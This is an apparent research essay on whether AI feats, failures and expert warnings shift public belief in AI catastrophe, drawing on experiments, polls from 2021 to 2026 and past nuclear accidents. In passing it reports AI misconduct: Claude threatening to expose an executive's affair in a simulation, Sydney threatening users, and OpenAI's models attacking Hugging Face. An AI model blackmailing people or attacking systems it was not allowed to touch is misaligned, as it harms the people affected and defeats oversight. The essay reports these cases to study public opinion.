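In 2024 the research group AI Impacts tested arguments for AI risk on about 570 Americans in four informal polls. Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would be to cause extinction or leave humans largely powerless, then read one of eleven arguments and estimated again. Because the question assumes that such AI is developed, it comes close to measuring belief about the danger alone. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the results as very confusing.

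In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts attributed this to the counterarguments printed under each argument, because estimates rose overall in later polls that left them out. In the main poll of 500 people, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

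The format of the question seemed to matter at least as much as the argument. People who clicked a range gave much lower estimates than people who typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because buttons marked "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer feel acceptable. People who used a slider changed their answers more often, both up and down, because it is hard to select the same point twice. A shift of 1.3 points is small compared with these effects.

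One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling. It did badly at raising their estimates of the risk, but two real arguments did worse.

The argument from expert opinion, which said that experts gave human extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, did worst. Before reading anything, participants gave a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24%. A commenter on the post suggested that people had moved towards the experts' number, which would be a sensible response. Warnings that quote expert probabilities may therefore reassure the people who started out most worried.

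Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people misusing catastrophic tools, raised estimates the most, ahead of arguments about AI as a new and hostile kind of agent. This fits the Quinnipiac finding that more Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own.

A live audience at Harvard University changed its views much more readily. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a book event in March 2026. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superhuman AI would kill everyone, then took questions from Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies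 carried on largely unimpeded.

The average answer rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but this apparent 20-point jump is mostly a result of the wide bands.

| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
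| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (by their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their beliefs most, as one would expect if people discount messages they have heard before. They also became more confident in their answers, though after only an hour. The fall among experts came from two people, so it is very weak evidence of how experts respond.

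The audience was far from typical. Its members had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median starting estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group, Soares was both the speaker and an author, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible pressure.

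Both the Harvard audience and AI Impacts' first group were given counterarguments, but belief in catastrophe mostly rose in the Harvard audience and mostly fell in the AI Impacts group. At Harvard, Soares could answer each objection as Kestin raised it, while the AI Impacts participants read objections with no reply. A reader of the AI Impacts post proposed testing the effect of replies by printing a response under each counterargument.

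### Human-like language and a packet about doom

News reports often say that an AI model "decided" to do something or "threatened" its user. Such human-like language could make a failure more frightening if it makes AI seem more like an agent with its own aims. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of this language on 815 Americans, who answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The articles were neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Half the participants read a version with human-like language, and the rest read the same material without it, with "how they think" changed to "the mechanisms behind them", for example.

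The wording made no substantial difference. For fears of losing control of AI, the results were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. But none of these articles described a dramatic failure, and wording might matter more in a story about a chatbot that threatens people.

Another 97 participants read a packet about the dangers of AI. It included an overview of catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn the public, and an Anthropic report on a simulation in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. It also described Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive tweets within a day of its release in 2016. Because some of these examples were control failures, the packet is closer to a demonstration than a page of arguments is.

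The packet lowered readers' opinion of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, while the neutral articles raised it slightly. The packet also reduced readers' confidence that testing can make AI safe. Agreement with statements about losing control fell by 0.14 points when one would expect it to rise, so the packet's effect on that fear was inconclusive.

Agreement fell in every group, by about 0.35 points among people who read about language models and 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. This is probably because Hou and colleagues asked about different statements before and after the reading. One earlier statement, that people may rely too much on AI for important decisions, is easy to accept. A later one was that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Hou and colleagues compared readers of the doom packet only with their own earlier answers,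 but those readers ended up more worried about losing control than the neutral groups, by roughly 0.2 points against one and 0.6 against the other.

In the two neutral groups, whose articles took no side on AI, people who had just read about film recommendations worried less about losing control than people who had just read about chatbots. The kind of AI a story brings to mind may therefore affect how worried people say they are, even when the story contains no warning.

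### What moves people to act

People can believe in a danger without acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, the researchers showed 1,063 people sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. The messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

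Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst, ranking last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach, of the Seismic Foundation, and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms instead.

This method ranks the messages against each other, so some theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. The test also did not ask participants how likely they thought extinction was. Many people might accept that AI could end humanity and still find a threat to their children's welfare more urgent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also describe a catastrophe but did moderately well, perhaps because people respond better when they can picture how the harm would happen.

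Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. Their test shows which theme came last, but not whether any of these explanations is right.

Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement in 2023 comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides, including a teenager's. A concrete harm seems to have drawn more interest than a warning from the people building the technology. But the people who searched for regulation did not necessarily fear catastrophe, and may have been thinking only about protecting children.

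### When the message is an event

No published experiment appears to have shown randomly chosen people a real AI success or failure and then measured their belief in catastrophe. The closest thing is a set of focus groups that Engagious, a message-testing firm, ran in the summer of 2026 and described in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened to a script and turned a dial to show their reactions.

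The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a plain account of the attack on Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect", that dangers which had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real, and that many participants were horrified.

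This is the best available evidence that a control failure can make catastrophe plausible to people whom warnings do not persuade, but it is weak. Engagious published no scores or group sizes and did not assign people to the two scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood science fiction. Engagious was trying to find an effective case for regulation, not to measure beliefs.

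Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face attack before the session, though OpenAI had disclosed its part more than three weeks before the August round began. An event that persuades people when someone explains it to them may have little effect on public opinion if most people never hear about it.

Engagious also tested a script that promised great advances in health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of these claims, but they might have responded differently to something AI had already achieved.

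Older research on robots offers some evidence about how people react to displays of ability. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes an experiment in which people watched mock interviews with a robot while a narrator explained what it could do. They saw a very human-like robot as a threat only if it outperformed humans. *Robocalypse?* cites work in which people saw autonomous robots as a danger to their physical safety and became opposed to robotics research. Both results suggest that a robot's ability or autonomy can alarm people even without an accident, but feeling threatened by a robot is very different from expecting a catastrophe.

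*Shaping Opinion* (2026), a small pilot study of encounters with AI systems that express opinions, found a similar pattern for chatbots. Participants summed up the experience in one word, and those who chose words such as "useful" wanted more regulation than those who chose words such as "weird", with average scores of 3.57 and 2.88. A smooth performance may have made the AI seem more powerful and so more in need of rules. But the study did not assign participants to smooth or clumsy encounters, and it grouped "boring" with words such as "weird", though a boring encounter is not necessarily a failure.

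People sometimes say that AI's mistakes reassure them. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023), Rethink Priorities asked Americans who rejected the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority to explain why. One wrote that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take down text messages reliably. Another thought AI's tendency to invent facts meant it would probably never be in a position to cause an extinction.

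About 9% of the objectors felt safe because they thought AI was under control. One argued that companies could "clearly" control their systems because they had managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. An impressive AI achievement might worry the person who complained about Siri, but an AI escaping from a test environment would do more to undermine the argument about control. Neither event would necessarily address the most common objection, given by 36%, that other problems mattered more. People often find reasons for a view after forming it, so these answers may not show what caused the view.

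Li and colleagues came close to running the missing experiment. They randomly gave participants either a plain description of someone using an invented chatbot, Waso, or the same description with a failure added, then asked what the consequences might be and how likely they were. They did not ask about catastrophe, so their survey cannot show whether the failures changed beliefs about it.

### What the existing experiments have in common

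Most of these studies tested messages about danger, and a reader can dismiss a warning by questioning the motives of whoever gives it. An event is harder to dismiss that way, although people can still disagree about what it means. This difference is limited, though, because most people learn about AI feats and failures from headlines, much as Hoes and Gilardi's participants learned about AI catastrophe.

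A more serious problem is that participants usually answered within minutes of reading. Georgiadis did not test how long the effect lasted but cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. At that rate, the 6.8-point rise in 2023 would have shrunk to 3.4 points. Nobody knows whether the effects of AI warnings fade faster or slower.

Participants may also try to give researchers the answer they want. People who estimate the chance of extinction, read a warning and then answer the same question again will probably guess the purpose of the study, and some will raise their estimate to be helpful. The dummy argument about music suggests that people can be generous in this way, since they rated it as highly as real arguments when told it was a reason to fear AI.

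### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would randomly assign each participant to read one short, true news story about an AI feat, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis; a competence failure, such as a miscounted word; a control failure, such as the Hugging Face attack; or something neutral. The neutral story should still mention AI, perhaps reporting that an AI company had moved offices, so that every group is thinking about the same subject. Each category should include several stories, in case one is unusually vivid.

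Participants would then answer two questions with a typed number, not a slider or a set of ranges:

- How likely is it that AI will become far more capable than humans in the next 30 years?
- If it does, how likely is it to cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control?

The three views predict different patterns.

| Story | Failures reassure, successes alarm | Failures alarm, successes reassure | People discount both |
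|---|---|---|---|
| Feat | Belief in power rises | Belief in danger falls | No change |
| Competence failure | Belief in power falls | Belief in danger rises a little | No change |
| Control failure | Belief in power rises if the AI was skilful and falls if it was clumsy | Belief in danger rises | No change |

The two beliefs need separate questions because changes in them can cancel out. Asking people how concerned they are would work badly because most Americans in Quinnipiac's polling already say they are concerned, so that figure has little room to rise.

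Researchers should ask about participants' general attitudes to AI a week or two before the experiment, in a survey on many subjects. This would show whether supporters and opponents of AI drew opposite lessons from the same story, as Plous's participants did. It would also avoid asking the catastrophe questions twice in one sitting and revealing the purpose of the study. At the end, researchers should ask participants whether they had already heard the story, since it may have changed their beliefs before the experiment began.

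The sample would have to be large. If one story shifts answers by a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers vary), researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 6,300 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift between two groups. They should ask the same questions again after about a month. If a third of the participants dropped out in the meantime, the researchers would have to start with about 9,400, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments.

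With more money, researchers could compare two kinds of control failure, a skilful attack and a clumsy incident such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The first two views disagree most about this comparison. Another group could read one story a week for a month, which would be closer to how the public hears about AI and would test Branwen's claim that people get used to its failures.

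## How public concern moved from 2021 to 2026

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence on whether real successes and failures change opinion comes from pollsters who have repeated the same question for several years. Our World in Data, which charts two long-running YouGov series on AI, notes that most surveys capture only a single moment. But Pew, Gallup, YouGov and Quinnipiac have each repeated at least one question, so the dates of their surveys can be compared with the dates of events.

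The table covers two questions about US opinion. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited. YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and its figures combine "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

| Date | Event | More concerned than excited | Concerned about the end of the human race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | | 37% | |
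| Nov 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | | |
| Dec 2022 | | 38% | |
| Feb–Mar 2023 | Sydney threatens users; OpenAI releases GPT-4; an open letter calls for a pause | | |
| Apr 2023 | | | 46% |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google; AI leaders sign a statement on extinction | | |
| Aug 2023 | | 52% | |
| Nov 2023 | | | 43% |
| Aug 2024 | | 51% | |
| Dec 2024 | | | 36% |
| Mar 2025 | | | 37% |
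| June 2025 | | 50% | 43% |
| Aug 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, which disappoints many users | | |
| June 2026 | | 52% | |
| July 2026 | OpenAI admits its models attacked Hugging Face | | |
| Sept 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| Nov 2026 | Claude proves the Riemann hypothesis | | |

### The jump in 2023

The largest change in Pew's series came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52%. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes that the 2021 question was slightly different, defining AI and referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew was already using the present wording by December 2022, so a change of wording can't explain the jump.

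ChatGPT's launch alone doesn't seem to explain it either. Pew's December survey began 12 days after the launch and found almost no change from the year before, although many Americans probably hadn't tried ChatGPT yet. The next seven months brought a more capable model, a chatbot that threatened its users, and warnings from some of the best-known people in the field. Pew had no survey in between, so its figures can't show whether people were alarmed by AI's abilities, its misbehaviour or the experts' warnings.

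On April 3, 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults polled were concerned about AI causing human extinction (YouGov, 2023). This was after Sydney, GPT-4 and the open letter, but before Hinton's departure and the statement on extinction. In November, the figure was 43% of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023), so the later warnings left no lasting increase in fear of extinction. Without a poll from before ChatGPT, we can't tell how much of the concern in April was new.

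In the same year, the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival rose by 10 points, which YouGov (2023) described as a sudden increase after six years of tracking. YouGov attributed the rise to both ChatGPT and the warnings, and their effects probably can't be separated. A jump in two countries, on two different questions, is unlikely to be sampling error.

### Flat on average

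Pew's figure has hardly moved since 2023. The readings of 52%, 51%, 50% and 52% differ by no more than chance would produce in surveys of this size. Over the same period AI improved enormously, winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Concern should have risen if these successes alarmed people, or fallen if they reassured them. The lack of change looks like good evidence that people discount demonstrations.

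However, the average combines large movements in opposite directions. McClain and Park (2026) break Pew's figures down by age in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Since 2023 concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Nobody has shown that AI's successes or failures caused either change. Worry about jobs is an obvious possible cause of the rise among younger adults, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Pew's concern question is about AI in daily life, so a person could become much more worried about extinction without changing their answer.

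Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The fall fits the idea that ordinary use makes people more comfortable with AI, but the rise does not. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%, yet attitudes got worse.

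Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), released in March, similarly found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Part of the increase in people expecting more harm came from people making up their minds. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%.

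Both rises happened too early for the summer's control failures to have caused them. According to Roser, Quinnipiac finished interviewing in March and Gallup in May. OpenAI did not admit its part in the Hugging Face attack until July 21.

### How capable people think AI is

Opinion may also have stayed flat because most people never noticed the successes. Even if successes can alarm people, they would increase fear only among those who come to think AI is more powerful, and the polls suggest that many had not.

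In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans how AI compared with professionals at 22 tasks, and how they expected it to compare in ten years. Each person was asked about 15 of the tasks, so about 750 people answered for each one.

| Task | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
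| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

These respondents expected AI to improve very little, except at a few physical or medical tasks, whereas people who study AI mostly argue about how fast it will improve. Gallup's figures are similar. On every task it asked about in both 2023 and 2026, Americans who said AI did worse than people outnumbered those who said it did better. The share saying "worse" fell by seven points for driving and five for medical advice, but most of those who changed their answer moved to "about the same".

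These answers concern people's belief about how likely powerful AI is, which the model multiplies by the chance of disaster if it arrives. Years of real progress had changed that belief very little by the spring of 2026. This doesn't rule out that a feat of AI could frighten the public, since people may not have noticed or believed the feats so far.

### Fear of extinction, wave by wave

YouGov's question about the end of the human race comes closest to measuring belief in catastrophe. Its wording has stayed the same, and all the samples come from the company's opt-in panel, but their sizes differ greatly. After the two large surveys of 2023, YouGov asked about 1,100 people at a time. Each of these smaller polls has a margin of error of about four points, so two of them have to differ by nearly six points before anyone can be confident that opinion has changed.

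By that standard, concern did fall after 2023. MarketingProfs reported that 36% were concerned in the survey that ended on December 3, 2024, seven points below the November 2023 figure. The later rise is less certain. YouGov (2025) found that the share rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, which is right at the limit of what chance could produce. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative is more convincing evidence because it rose across four readings, from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June.

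The cause of the rise in early 2025 is unclear. Fear of losing one's own job is an unlikely explanation, because the share of workers worried about this was 35% in June, almost the same as in 2023 and 2024. The share who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry had fallen from 48% in August 2024 to 31%. No single AI success or failure from those months stands out the way ChatGPT's launch does.

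In March 2026, YouGov reported that 41% of Americans were concerned about the end of the human race. This figure does not belong in the series because the question was about "a technology", not AI, and some of the 41% may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

### GPT-5 and the Riemann proof

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation. It disappointed many users, and commentators took it as a sign that progress was slowing. If such failures reassure people, public concern should have fallen in the following months.

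Negative expectations of AI barely changed after the launch. In June 2025, 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be negative, and 46% did the following spring. The share expecting positive effects was 26% in June, and YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) found 26% again in January, five months after the launch. It reached 31% by spring, which could be a slight warming or noise. Quinnipiac and Gallup both recorded more negativity over a longer period that includes the launch.

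This is weak evidence against the reassurance view. The question about society covers jobs, misinformation and loneliness as well as catastrophe, and a disappointing product launch mainly interests people who follow the industry. Most Americans may not have known that GPT-5 was expected to be better.

There is no evidence yet on whether the mathematical proofs of November 2026 raised or lowered public concern. No pollster appears to have repeated any of these questions since Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. The most recent poll that Roser compares, an Ipsos survey for ABC News and the Washington Post, finished on October 13. In it, 17% of Americans called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2% an "extremely good" one. Pew and Gallup usually ask their questions once a year, in spring or summer, so their next results will also reflect many other events since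 their last surveys.

### September 2026

Americans probably heard more about extinction from AI in September 2026 than in any other month. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) sets out the sequence. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay arguing for a slower pace, which Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed. President Trump said on September 11 that he had no concerns about extinction, and soon afterwards called such fears a hoax.

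These warnings were not themselves demonstrations, but they came seven weeks after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, and the Quinnipiac University Poll introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Any effect on opinion would come from both the incident and the people interpreting it.

Polls followed almost immediately. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between September 13 and 15 and found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, made up of 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. CBS News published its poll on September 18, and Quinnipiac reported on September 30 that 73% were concerned about human survival.

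SmarterArticles concludes that belief in catastrophe "rose on cue", but the two polls it compares asked different questions. In a YouGov survey for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Politico's 63% includes people who answered "moderate" when asked about the risk, and a person can see a moderate risk of something they think unlikely. Without those people, Politico's figure is 37%, which would suggest a fall from 53% instead of a 10-point rise.

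Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. This poll and those from October and September used different questions, samples and pollsters, so comparing them doesn't show that extinction fears halved between October and June or more than doubled by September.

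Quinnipiac repeated one question, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 55% expected more harm, and in September 53% did. The share expecting more good was 34% both times. The measure barely changed after the attack on Hugging Face, the resignation and the extinction estimates. But it is a poor way to detect fear of extinction, because someone who became convinced that AI might kill everyone in ten years could still expect it to help in their daily life until then.

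YouGov's reports suggest the opposite. YouGov published the results of an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21 as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the week of the warnings. Together with the rise among liberals on the question about the end of the human race, these reports make it likely that concern specifically about AI's dangers rose in 2026, though it is unclear how much of that rise happened in September.

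Jain's poll also asked voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6% chose AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not choose AI. Repeating the poll would show whether the events of September made people more convinced of the risk, more concerned to act, both or neither.

### Liberals and conservatives

The clearest change in belief about catastrophe is a growing political divide. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, while the share among conservatives was almost unchanged at 44%.

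Other questions show the same reversal. In August 2023, WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. On Pew's question about concern and excitement, Republicans were about 15 points more concerned than Democrats in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, and by June 2026 Democrats were more concerned, by 56% to 49%. The gap was wider in the September Economist/YouGov poll, where 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

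A change like this can easily go unnoticed in a national average. If liberals make up about a quarter of American adults, a 19-point rise among them adds less than five points to the overall figure, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance in a poll of 1,100 people.

The gap in Pew's series had already closed by June 2025, so much of the reversal took place before the control failures of 2026. The timing fits the change of administration better. The Washington Times (2026) reported from the Axios Harris poll that Republicans and Democrats thought about equally well of AI companies in 2024, and that two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. In between, a president who favoured rapid AI development had taken office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats, previously less sceptical than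 Republicans that the government could regulate AI, were more sceptical by February 2026. People often take their position on an unfamiliar subject from politicians they trust. Democrats may also worry because they think the people now overseeing AI will do it badly.

Neither explanation is complete. Some prominent Republicans, such as Senator Hawley, want stricter rules for AI companies, and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. Conservatives also did not become less worried about extinction after 2023, though they might have if they were simply following the president.

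How often people use AI might also affect their concern. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 28% of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal ones. If regular use is reassuring, it could have held conservative concern down. But the evidence on use is contradictory. In an April 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. In December 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, which was above average. In June 2025, however, 51% of weekly users expected AI's effect on society to be positive and 27% expected it to be negative. Regular users may like the products but fear where they are leading, or the people who use AI may have changed between 2023 and 2025. Dislike of AI may also keep many liberals from using it, in which case use would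 not explain the difference in concern.

Whatever its cause, the split is hard to explain if failures generally alarm people or generally reassure them. Liberals and conservatives heard about the same chatbots, the same hacking attack and the same proofs, so on either view the two groups should have moved in the same direction, even if by different amounts. The pattern is closer to what Plous found among supporters and opponents of a technology, except that Plous's participants already disagreed about the technology, whereas liberals and conservatives started out equally worried about AI. They may have been fitting events to their politics instead of to any settled view of AI.

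### Why timing does not prove cause

A rise in a poll is hard to attribute to a particular AI demonstration because demonstrations rarely happen in isolation. In 2023, AI successes, AI failures and expert warnings all came within a few months. In 2026, the Hugging Face attack led to bills in Congress, and the president responded to the September warnings within days, so many people probably heard about the danger and their party's position on it in the same news bulletin.

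Fear of job losses was rising at the same time. The share of people expecting AI to reduce employment rose seven points in two years in Pew's surveys, six points in one year in Gallup's and 14 points in Quinnipiac's. People who are angry about losing work to AI may well give gloomier answers to every question about it, including questions about human survival.

Public concern can also affect how much attention an incident gets. Editors give more space to an AI incident when readers are already uneasy, so an incident may look influential partly because concern was rising before it happened. Forgotten incidents are missing from the list of events, and nobody checks whether the polls moved after them.

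Better survey design would solve some of these problems, starting with interviewing the same people more than once. When pollsters draw a fresh sample each time, part of any change comes from reaching different people. With two separate samples of 1,000, a change smaller than about 4.4 points could be chance. If the same 1,000 people answer twice and their answers are strongly correlated (0.7, say), the threshold falls to about 2.4 points.

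Pollsters could also interview people continuously. If a pollster had interviewed 250 randomly chosen people every day in September, comparing the four days before Coxon's resignation with the four days beginning with it would have shown whether opinion shifted that week. A gradual trend, such as growing fear for jobs, could not produce a sudden jump from one week to the next. But the comparison could not separate the effects of Coxon's warning, Hubinger's estimate and the president's reply.

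Surveys that ask people whether they heard about an incident can compare those who did with those who did not. If concern rises from 40% to 48% in the first group and from 35% to 37% in the second, the two-point rise is a rough measure of the effect of everything else, which leaves six points for the incident. People who follow the news differ from people who don't, so this works only if concern in the two groups had been changing at the same rate beforehand. Checking that requires several earlier surveys.

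The most convincing method is to run an experiment within a panel, giving a randomly chosen half an accurate account of an incident and leaving the other half to hear about it on their own or not at all. Most of Engagious's focus-group participants had not heard of the Hugging Face attack, so such an account would probably be new to many panel members.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania may already have the beginnings of such a study. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), they asked a randomly recruited panel the same core questions about AI from February to March and again from June to July, interviewing largely the same people. The second round ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. A third round would show how those people's views have changed since. To find out whether the attack, the September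 warnings or the Riemann proof changed those views, the researchers would also need to ask which of the three each person had heard about.

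## How long alarm lasted after nuclear accidents and self-driving car crashes

OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack only in July 2026, so polls can't yet show how long any alarm the attack caused will last. The record is longer for nuclear power and self-driving cars, which pollsters asked about before and after well-known accidents. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, researchers in two countries surveyed the same people again.

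### Three Mile Island

Before the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979, Americans who supported building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 points in the Harris poll. Shortly afterwards the lead was one point. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* shows that the lead recovered to 19 points by August, as the accident dropped out of the headlines. It shrank again when a commission of inquiry published its report in late October, and opponents outnumbered supporters in two polls that autumn. By January 1980 supporters led by 12 points.

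After nine months, supporters had regained a little under half of the lead they had lost. The autumn dip suggests that an official report can revive alarm without another accident. A poll taken only once a year, in August, would have recorded a fall of seven points instead of 25, and annual polls on AI could understate a fall in the same way.

Opinions about safety hardly changed. In October 1978 and again the week after the accident, Harris asked how safe nuclear plants were. The share answering "not so safe" rose two points, to 30%, and the share calling the plants very or somewhat safe rose from 64% to 67%. People had turned against building more plants, but on this measure they did not think the existing ones were more dangerous.

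One possible reason is that many people already expected accidents. Between half and three-quarters of respondents in three early national polls rejected the idea that Three Mile Island was a freak occurrence. In the Washington, D.C., area, 52% thought a much worse accident was at least somewhat likely. These answers are consistent with the accident having high signal value, but without earlier answers to the same questions, we can't tell whether it changed anyone's mind.

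Opposition had also been growing for months. In October 1978 Harris found for the first time that a clear majority, 56% to 35%, opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community. A CBS News and New York Times poll shortly after the accident found almost the same result. Resources also describes the accident as ambiguous, much like the breakdowns in Plous's experiment. Supporters were encouraged that nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while opponents thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

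### Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 killed about 30 people within three months, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023). The World Health Organization's estimate of about 9,000 later cancer deaths is disputed.

Ortwin Renn, one of Kasperson's co-authors on social amplification, gathered the European and American polls about a year later. The table gives the main changes he reported in *Public responses to Chernobyl*.

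| Country and opinion | Before | Soon after |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany: in favour of the nuclear programme | 52% (1982) | 29% |
| United Kingdom: in favour of more nuclear power | 34% (March 1986) | 18% (May 1986) |
| United States: opposed to nuclear power | about 44% | 49% |
| United States: opposed to a plant in their neighbourhood | 60% (1979) | 70% (May 1986) |

The British figures measure the size of the shock most reliably because the two surveys were only two months apart. The West German comparison begins four years before the accident, so support may already have been falling. A year after Chernobyl, West German support had recovered by nearly ten points but was still well below its 1982 level.

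Renn thought that how long the alarm lasted depended partly on how many people had made up their minds beforehand. After Three Mile Island, opposition rose in West Germany, France, Britain and most of Scandinavia, but within a year confidence was back to its old level or higher. The crisis in Iran helped in Germany by making imported oil look unreliable. In Spain and Italy, where many people had no firm opinion, the public became more sceptical and stayed that way for years. Renn compared this to inoculation, because someone committed to nuclear power is nearly immune to bad news about it, while an undecided person may use the news to choose a side.

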